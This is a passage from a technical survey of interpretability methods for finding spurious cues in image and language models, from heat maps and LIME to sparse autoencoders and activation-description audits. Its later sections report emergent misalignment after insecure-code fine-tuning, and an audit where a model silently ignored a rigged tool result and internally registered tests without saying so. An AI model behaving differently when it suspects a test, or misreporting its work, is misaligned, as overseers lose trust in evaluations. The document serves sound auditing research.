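The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which is the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel. If f_c(x) is the network's score for class *c* on image *x*, the heat of pixel *i* is

heat(i) = | ∂f_c(x) / ∂xᵢ |

Suppose brightening one pixel of a hospital tag by 0.01 raises the score for pneumonia by 0.03, and brightening one pixel of the lung by the same amount raises it by 0.001. The slopes are 3 and 0.1, so the tag's pixel is 30 times as bright on the map. A program computes the slopes for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network, much as it does when adjusting the parameters during training.

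Raw gradient maps are noisy, and several methods refine them. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image, usually black, to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score itself and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score.

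Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that does not need the weights at all, only the ability to run the model. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes many copies in which a random selection of the pieces is missing. It runs the model on each copy *z*, then fits a simple formula *g* that adds up one weight for each piece still present:

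choose g to minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output, and π(z) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, so the closest copies count most. LIME also limits how many pieces can have a nonzero weight, because a list of hundreds would not help a reader.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a message containing the words "Posting", "Host" and "belief" a 0.90 probability of being about atheism. Removing "Posting" lowers the probability to 0.55, removing "Host" lowers it to 0.80, removing "belief" lowers it to 0.88, and removing both "Posting" and "Host" lowers it to 0.45. All five results exactly fit a formula that starts at 0.43 and adds 0.35 for "Posting", 0.10 for "Host" and 0.02 for "belief". The classifier hardly uses "belief", the only word related to religion.

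The formula describes the model only near this one message, and another message could produce quite different weights. Some behaviour does not fit this kind of formula at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

### Concept tests and influence rankings

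The best-known concept test is TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To find out whether a network that estimates age from X-rays of hands depends on a hospital tag, the tester collects images with tags and images without them, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity of one layer. A simple algorithm then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of recordings. The direction at right angles to the boundary, *v*, represents the concept. For an image of the class in question, the tester calculates how the class score would change if the layer's activity *h* moved slightly in that direction:

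sensitivity = ∇f_c(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive. A tester can always find some boundary, even between two random sets of images, so testers usually repeat the procedure to check that the result is not due to chance. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each boundary 100 times, using 325 images per concept. The tester has to think of the concept first, as with the word lists used to test word vectors.

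An influence ranking answers a question about training: if one training example had counted slightly more, how much would the error on this test input have changed? Koh and Liang derived an approximate answer in 2017:

influence(xᵢ, x_t) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

ℓ is the error (or loss), and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Roughly, ∇ℓ(xᵢ) describes how training on example *i* changes the parameters, and ∇ℓ(x_t) describes which changes affect the error on the test input. *H* is a table of how the gradient changes as the parameters change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so programs have to approximate it for any sizeable network, and the approximation can be inaccurate. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this by ranking the examples for a simpler model they trained to imitate the network.

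To find a hospital tag this way, a designer would look up the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray and notice that they all have tags too.

### Cues that explanations uncovered

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. The explanation for one message showed that the prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message's header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

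The best-known example of LIME involves a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. In a small study, they showed students the classifier's predictions, then LIME's explanations of them. After seeing the explanations, more of the students named snow as a likely cause and fewer trusted the classifier. This was an easy case, however, because snow is visible in the pictures and simple to name.

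*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compares two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both did very well on the test pictures of horses. On some of these pictures, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the older model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag with the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had planted this cue, and it had gone unnoticed in a collection that many researchers used.

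The researchers then edited images to test the suspicion raised by the heat map, and the results confirmed that the older model relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older model much less confident but barely changed the network's decision. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Looking through heat maps one by one takes an expert a long time, so the same researchers partly automated the work. Their program makes a heat map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps using spectral clustering, a standard technique that also indicates how many distinct groups there are. A person then looks at the groups instead of the individual maps. The older model's horse maps fell into four groups: horses and riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment.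 The tags probably formed two groups because they lie in different places in upright and wide pictures. If so, a cue that could appear anywhere in a picture would be harder to find this way.

The grouping recovered a tag the researchers already knew about. It also revealed a cue they had missed when they checked the maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so they had filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

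### Models with known faults

Designers cannot learn from successes like these how often explanations miss a cue, because no one can count the cues that stayed hidden. Adebayo and colleagues therefore built models whose faults they knew. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. To make a faulty hand model, they put the tag "MGH" on the training images of children before puberty. Other faulty models learned to rely on vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on a cue.

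They then compared heat maps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The known-cue measure compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag, so a high value is good. For an unknown cue, they assumed the designer sees only untagged images, and compared the faulty model's maps of these with a normal model's. A high value is bad because it means the faulty model looks normal. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged image, and a high value means the normal model looks faulty. A variant of this measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

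| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

An explanation of a model's prediction on a tagged image usually highlights the tag if the model relies on it, but it also tends to do so if the model ignores the tag. The gradient map of a faulty model has a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map, compared with 0.56 for a normal model. For the dogs, the normal models scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty ones. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it unless someone investigates further, as the researchers did with the Ferrari.

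The blurred background hardly showed up on the maps at all, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew exactly where to look.

The values for the unknown cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of the tag, but on their own scale 0.37 is only a weak similarity, so the two models' maps of untagged images looked different. Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, is the only method in the table that clearly supports their conclusion. Still, a designer with one model to check has no normal model to compare it with. Two sound models that started training from different random parameters might also give different maps, and the designer could not conclude from an unusual map that a tag was the cause.

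TCAV did better in one respect, detecting the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them by name, without falsely flagging the normal models. It failed to detect the blur. The other concepts they tested were parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Scores for these did not differ significantly between the faulty and normal models, so a designer who tested only for them would have learned nothing about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

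Influence rankings did place tagged training images higher for a tagged test image when the model was faulty. But a common sign of a healthy model is that the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image, and the faulty models did better on this measure than the normal ones. This makes sense because the tag marks a single class. A designer who relied on this measure would have trusted the faulty model more.

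### Why an input without the cue gives little away

A heat map scores the parts of an input, so if an X-ray has no tag, there are no tag pixels to score. The model may well have called the X-ray healthy because the tag was missing, but the heat map can't highlight a missing tag. This limit is easy to see in LIME, which only removes pieces of the image and so can't add a tag.

Gradients are a partial exception because they measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, including pixels in an empty corner. Whether the gradient map highlights that corner depends on how the network detects the tag. For example, a network might detect a 20-pixel tag with a unit that counts the matching pixels, subtracts 15, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. On a tagged image the unit outputs 5, and a small change in any of the 20 pixels changes its output. On an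 empty corner the count is 0, so a small change to any one pixel has no effect and the map is dark there, although adding the whole tag would change the diagnosis.

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, gives examples of both outcomes. One model learned from pictures in which every cat had a watermark. Its gradient maps generally marked the corner where the watermark would have been, even on pictures without one, though less clearly. A second model learned from pictures in which only half of the cats had watermarks. It often mistook cats without watermarks for dogs, but very few of its maps for those pictures marked the corner. Some of these mistakes may have had nothing to do with the watermark, because the model had also learned to use the animals themselves.

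A map can also highlight the right part of an image when the model is relying on the wrong feature of that part. Another model in the article used the animal's colour to tell cats from dogs. Its maps highlighted the face and body, which are also the areas a sound model should use.

### A study of 200 people

Similarity scores do not measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that recognised dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw TCAV scores, some saw influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

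| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No kind of explanation led people who had not been told about the cues to clearly reject the faulty models. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call the methods ineffective, which is slightly too harsh. Participants who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty models a point lower than the control group did, and a point lower than they rated the normal models, so they seem to have had some doubt. But a designer deciding whether to release a model can easily overrule a doubt they can't explain. Participants who saw influence rankings didn't show even that doubt, and rated the faulty and normal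 models the same, at 3.

Knowing about the cues helped only with TCAV, where the median fell to 2. The median for heat maps stayed at 3, perhaps because they can highlight a tag or a stripe in a normal model too. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and a group of experienced auditors might have done better.

### Does the explanation contain the signal?

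Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the measures in that work are hard to interpret and cannot fairly compare different kinds of explanation. They tested the measures on invented heat maps for pictures of simple shapes. Maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where a perfect map scores 1. Most of each picture was presumably empty, so almost any two maps of it would look similar. This is a serious objection to the raw similarity scores, but not to the study of people, which did not use them.

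They instead replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones. They gave the classifier explanations from 70 of each, labelled "faulty" or "normal", then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the share it classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, so a score well above that means the explanations contain information about the fault.

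The models recognised simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole picture. On the more colourful of the two image sets, heat maps scored 0.99 to 1.00 for all three cues, influential examples scored 0.68 to 0.87, and a concept method scored 0.57 to 0.72. On the other set, influential examples did best, at 0.80 to 0.89, and heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83.

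On the colourful images, the classifier could identify faulty models at least 98% of the time even from heat maps of pictures that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Learning to rely on a cue evidently changes how a network handles other images, and this affects the heat maps. So although a map cannot mark an absent tag, it may still differ from a sound model's map in some other way.

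However, Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see these traces. Their classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, with the right answer for each, before it judged a new one, whereas a designer usually has one model and no answers. The training models also had the same cue that the classifier later had to detect, so its success does not show that it would recognise the traces of a cue that nobody had thought of. To test that, someone would have to train it on many different cues and try it on a new one. The experiments do not contradict the study of 200 people, because no human readers took part and explanations can contain a signal that people cannot read.

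### Tokens and training pixels

Two methods from 2025 address particular weaknesses of ordinary heat maps. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use a feature of vision transformers, a type of network that cuts each image into square patches called tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens of 16 by 16. Blacking out part of an image can confuse a network, because the black square is itself an unfamiliar sight. A vision transformer can simply leave a token out. Kang and colleagues remove the tokens one at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls:

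Δₖ = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

Using a box that a person has drawn around the object, they then divide the largest fall in confidence for a token outside the box by the largest fall for a token inside it. If the largest fall is 0.10 outside the box and 0.04 inside it, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model depends more on something outside the object.

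On ImageNet pictures that three differently trained models all classified correctly, the average ratio ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. Pictures with very high ratios included some in which the most important tokens covered a watermark. But the highest averages were for classes like "space bar" and "ping-pong ball", where the object is tiny and the rest of the picture can reasonably help identify it. In other cases the box was misplaced. Kang and colleagues had to examine several hundred images to tell these causes apart.

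This comes closer to a search for an unknown cue, since nobody planted the watermarks and the method needs only the box, not a list of suspected cues. It would still miss a cue inside the box, such as the colour of the animal, and it might underrate a cue that covers many tokens, because removing one token leaves the rest in place. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the ratios against cases where the true cue was known, so there is no way to tell how many cues the method missed. They also did not test whether people who had not been told what to look for would find the cue.

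In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) address cases where the cue is missing from the test image by drawing the heat map on the training images instead. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. An ordinary heat map of one such test image mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not help explain the mistake.

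Their method first scores how much each training image affects the test image. If g_train and g_test are the gradients of the model's error on the two images with respect to its parameters, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S = cos(g_train, g_test)

A score near 1 means a training step on the first image would also reduce the error on the second. The method then calculates how *S* changes with each pixel of the training image, ∂S/∂xᵢ, and displays the result as a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the square was the brightest part of the map.

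In a further experiment with dogs, ships and cars, Bacha and George varied the share of dog pictures that had a coloured square. This time they tested the method on pictures of ships with the square added. As the share of dog pictures with the square rose, the network relied more on the square, and more of the brightest pixels fell inside it.

The researchers planted the cue in both experiments, so they knew where it was, and they did not ask anyone else to find it. A designer who looked through the training pictures would also have noticed a red square on the sheep. A harder trial would use a cue like the blurred background and give the maps to someone who does not know that anything is wrong.

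## Checking a model through its internal features

A heat map can highlight an animal's body without showing whether the network responds to its shape or its colour. To tell these apart, a designer has to find out what the activity inside the network represents. At each layer, this activity is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. A designer can collect the inputs that excite each neuron most and look for what they have in common, but the results are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

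### Why single neurons are hard to read

The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of activity across many neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

woman = (1, 0), hospital = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)

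A text about a hospital might activate that direction with a strength of 2, giving the activity (−1, 1.74). Both neurons are active, and neither stands for hospitals. Someone who knows the three directions can still identify the concept by taking the dot product of the activity with each direction, which gives about 2 for "hospital" and about −1 for the other two. A text about a woman in a hospital, with a strength of 1 for each concept, gives about 0.5 for both and −1 for "French". The signal is weaker but still identifies the right concepts. If all three concepts are equally strong, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, which is usually true of text because most concepts are irrelevant to any one passage.

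### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions in a real network beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from recordings of the first network's activity. Its encoder turns the activity *x* into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *vᵢ* and adds up the results to rebuild the activity:

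x ≈ x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here *b* is a constant and the strengths fᵢ cannot be negative. Training minimises two things at once:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the features. In the two-neuron example, the activity (−1, 1.74) equals 2 × hospital. It also equals 3 × hospital + 1 × woman + 1 × French, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but their total strengths are 2 and 5, so the description with a single feature has the lower loss. The penalty also introduces a small reconstruction error. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the strength of "hospital" is 1.9 instead of 2. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions.

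In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small language model of 70 million parameters. Each dictionary used 32,768 features to represent the 512 numbers in a layer's activity. The reconstructions still missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in that activity. If a cue lies in the missing part, the dictionary has no feature for it that a designer could find.

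A dictionary can also have too few features for the model. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that narrow sparse autoencoders fail on correlated features, blending concepts that tend to occur together. This is a problem when looking for unwanted correlations, because the cue and the label also tend to occur together.

### From a label to evidence of reliance

The autoencoder's features have numbers but no labels. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and checks which words become more or less likely when the feature is switched off. The label may fit those passages and still be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model and a set of texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on all of them could represent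 "doctor" or "male". If the neuron represents "doctor" and makes the model choose a masculine word, the model is biased, but if it represents "male", the model is only following the text. To find out which it represents, the tester needs a text about a female doctor or a man with another job.

Even a correct label shows only that the network represents a concept, and the network may not use it for the prediction in question. To test that, researchers switch the feature off and measure what happens to the output:

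effect of feature i = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

Switching off tens of thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from the gradient, as −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's strength and *m* is any measure of the output, such as the error on the right answer. If a feature has a strength of 3 and the slope of the error is −0.2, switching it off should raise the error by about 0.6. The estimate can be wrong if the slope changes between 3 and 0, for the same reason that a gradient heat map can be dark in a corner where a tag would matter. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

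### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used these effects in a method called SHIFT, which removes a cue without needing labelled examples that contradict it. They took biographies from a public dataset and trained a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly.

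The researchers first computed which features contributed to the classifier's accuracy on this training set, and found 67. They then read example passages for each feature, taken from a large general collection of text, and judged whether the feature was related to the profession. They judged that 55 were not, including features that promote words associated with women, and switched all 55 off. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided biographies with those features still off.

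The final test used equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column in the table gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
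| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, the best result anyone could expect. Using neurons instead of features worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using the gender labels. They had also planned to have people judge the neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

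Switching off those features nearly eliminated the relationship, which is strong evidence that the classifier relied on gender through them. The experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT would find a cue nobody expected, because Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and had set up the experiment so that gender was the cue. Someone who didn't know this might still have noticed a long list of features about women, but a subtler cue could seem relevant to the job.

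Later work moved SHIFT to larger models and removed the human reader. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with more than two billion parameters, and had a language model judge the features. The scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so its decisions made only a modest difference. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, dropped the judge altogether and defined a score:

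S = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with ideal training − accuracy before)

With the figures from the table, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But *SAEBench* chooses which features to remove using a classifier trained on gender labels. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary separates gender from profession, but is little evidence of whether anyone would have thought to check for gender. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that the score depends on incidental settings, such as the batch size used to train that classifier.

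### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A designer who has fine-tuned an existing model can narrow the search to what the fine-tuning changed. This has become important for language models because training on a narrow task can have broad side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history or personal problems. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

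It can be understood as an unwanted correlation. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write a model's response as a mixture over the personas, or kinds of writer, that it can imitate:

P(response | prompt) = Σ P(response | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Every example of flawed code in the training set fits a malicious writer, so fine-tuning raises the probability of that persona for all prompts, including those unrelated to code. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account, because the broad misalignment did not appear when the prompts asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes.

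In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the persona directly. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had risen most. In ordinary text, one of these features was most active on passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned. Changing the feature in both directions gives better evidence that it contributes to misalignment than the rise in activity alone.

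Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with the original without using a dictionary. They subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote made it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data. But these traces of the fine-tuning data largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into that data. Commercial developers usually train on broad mixtures, so the method may work less well on their models than on experimental models fine-tuned on narrow data.

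Another, much easier way to compare two models is to give both the same prompts and ask a language model to describe how the answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which makes it a sensible first step for a designer. Looking inside the model is worth the extra effort when the behaviour appears only on prompts that nobody thought to include.

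### Reading the change in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare the parameters, or weights, before and after fine-tuning, without running any prompts. They use a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a limited change ΔW to add to them. Any such change is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, of size σ, responds to one direction *v* in the incoming activity and adds to one direction *u* in the outgoing activity. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take the largest piece as the unwanted correlation. They reason that a persona is the same in every training example, so all the examples push the weights in one direction, whereas a complex task pushes them in many. If both contributed a total push of 1,000 and the task divided its push equally among 16 directions, the persona's one direction would receive 1,000 and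 each of the task's would receive 1,000 / √16 = 250.

Their proof needs three assumptions:

- The unwanted factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- The task has many separate parts of similar importance, as insecure code does with its different kinds of flaw.
- The unwanted factor is "surprising", in that the original model had little reason to connect it with the task, so its average push *a* is much larger than the task's average push *t*.

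Under these assumptions, the match between the largest piece and the true factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − 2t / (a√r) − a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows

where *r* is the number of directions in the task. With 16 directions, a factor that pushes ten times as hard as the task gives a match of at least 0.95, if the number of examples is very large. A factor that pushes equally hard gives at least 0.5. One that pushes a quarter as hard gives "at least −1", which is no guarantee of anything.

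Their remedy, GRASP, restarts fine-tuning from the original model and subtracts from every update the part that lies along the largest piece. It doesn't change how the original model already used that direction. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all of the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a small chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. In a model fine-tuned on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, it more than halved the resulting drift in political answers.

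These results support the claim that the largest piece carried the unwanted behaviour in all three cases. But the surprise assumption limits the method to correlations that are new to the model. A language model has already learned from ordinary text that nurses are usually women, so the gender cue in the biographies might not produce a large enough push. Some piece is also always the largest, whether or not it carries unwanted behaviour, and the method doesn't label what it does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that someone with domain knowledge should judge whether to remove it, since it could carry the task the model is meant to learn.

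A method called BEE does name the cue. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, use models such as CLIP, which turns both images and phrases into vectors in the same space. They add a layer with one set of weights for each class, and start each set at the vector for the class's name. During training the weights for "fire truck" drift away from the words "fire truck" towards whatever helps to predict the label. A captioning program describes the training images, another program extracts phrases, and a language model deletes those that refer to a class. Every remaining phrase *c* gets a score for each class *k*:

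score = w_k · M(c) − the lowest value of w · M(c) for any class

*M(c)* is the phrase's vector, and *w_k* are the trained weights. The highest-scoring phrases indicate suspected unwanted correlations. For "fire truck", they included "firemen".

To check this suspicion, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and inspected them by hand. The model recognised every peafowl in the plain pictures. It recognised only 5.3% of those with firemen and labelled 93.4% of these pictures "fire truck", although none contained one. ImageNet has about 50 validation pictures per class, and a peafowl with firemen is unlikely to be among them, so counting errors on that set would not have revealed the problem. Other networks trained on ImageNet also missed peafowl in the pictures with firemen. ResNet50 recognised 30.1% of them, and the newer Swin-B recognised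 81.5%.

BEE also works on text. In notes on chest examinations, it flagged "chest examination" as a cue for "no finding", presumably because notes on healthy patients often mention the examination. Adding the phrase to every note reduced the share of real findings that the classifier caught by 2.2%, a much smaller effect than the firemen had. Păduraru and colleagues give detailed tests of only a few striking image cases, so a designer cannot tell from them how many of the other flagged cues are false alarms. The method also depends on captions. Nobody would mention a trace of image compression in a caption, and few people would mention a small hospital tag.

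### Circuits in a vision transformer

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) maps connections between features throughout a vision transformer. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to approximate the network's computations instead of only reconstructing its activity. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The weight of a connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is the dot product of what *s* writes and what *t* reads. A chain of these connections, called a circuit, might lead from fur texture to "four-legged animal" to "dog".

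Two features can have a large weight between them but rarely be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by the share of images on which both features are active. A weight of 2.0 between features that are both active on 1% of images becomes 0.02, and a weight of 0.5 between features that are both active on 20% becomes 0.10. The researchers look for shortcuts by comparing the strength of a connection with how often its features are active together.

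They then tested whether the connections matter. For 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the activity of each of the ten most important features with its average, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they chose the ten features by raw weights instead, accuracy fell only to 48%, and replacing ten random features did not lower it. The accuracy of another network, DINO, fell less, from 76% to 62%. On Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, they report that intervening on circuits beat existing methods by 11.0%.

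The circuits that Chen and colleagues describe as independent of the input are only partly so, because the adjusted weights depend on the images used to count coincidences. A cue missing from those images gets a weight of zero. A person also still has to judge the connections listed by their search for shortcuts, although they describe the search as needing no domain knowledge.

### Translating activity into text

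Reading thousands of features takes a long time, and a fixed dictionary can express only the concepts it contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. One copy of the language model receives the activity *h* at a single token and writes a short description *z*. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training reduces the error:

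loss = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy cannot rebuild the activity well. The reward therefore favours informative text, but it does not require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

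The researchers used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before any Russian appeared in the model's answer. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with champagne. In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming answer and almost never any other foreign language.

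This led them to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's first language from faint cues in the English. They searched the data and found such pairs. This is the most convincing case in the audit because the confirmation came from outside the model.

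In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence each other. It also showed more influence from the earlier answer than from the tool. This supports the explanation, but the graph relies on sparse autoencoders and shares their weaknesses.

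The audit also examined whether Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test. This matters because checks on a model's outputs are unreliable if it behaves differently in tests. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of answers were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its own text that it might be in a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were also counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

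Nobody can check these counts against the truth, so the researchers tested whether they changed as expected. The counts were higher for evaluations than for real use. They rose when the researchers strengthened an internal direction associated with testing, fell when they weakened it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The measure is still rough, because on one evaluation the descriptions gave a lower count than the number of times the model openly wrote that it might be in a test.

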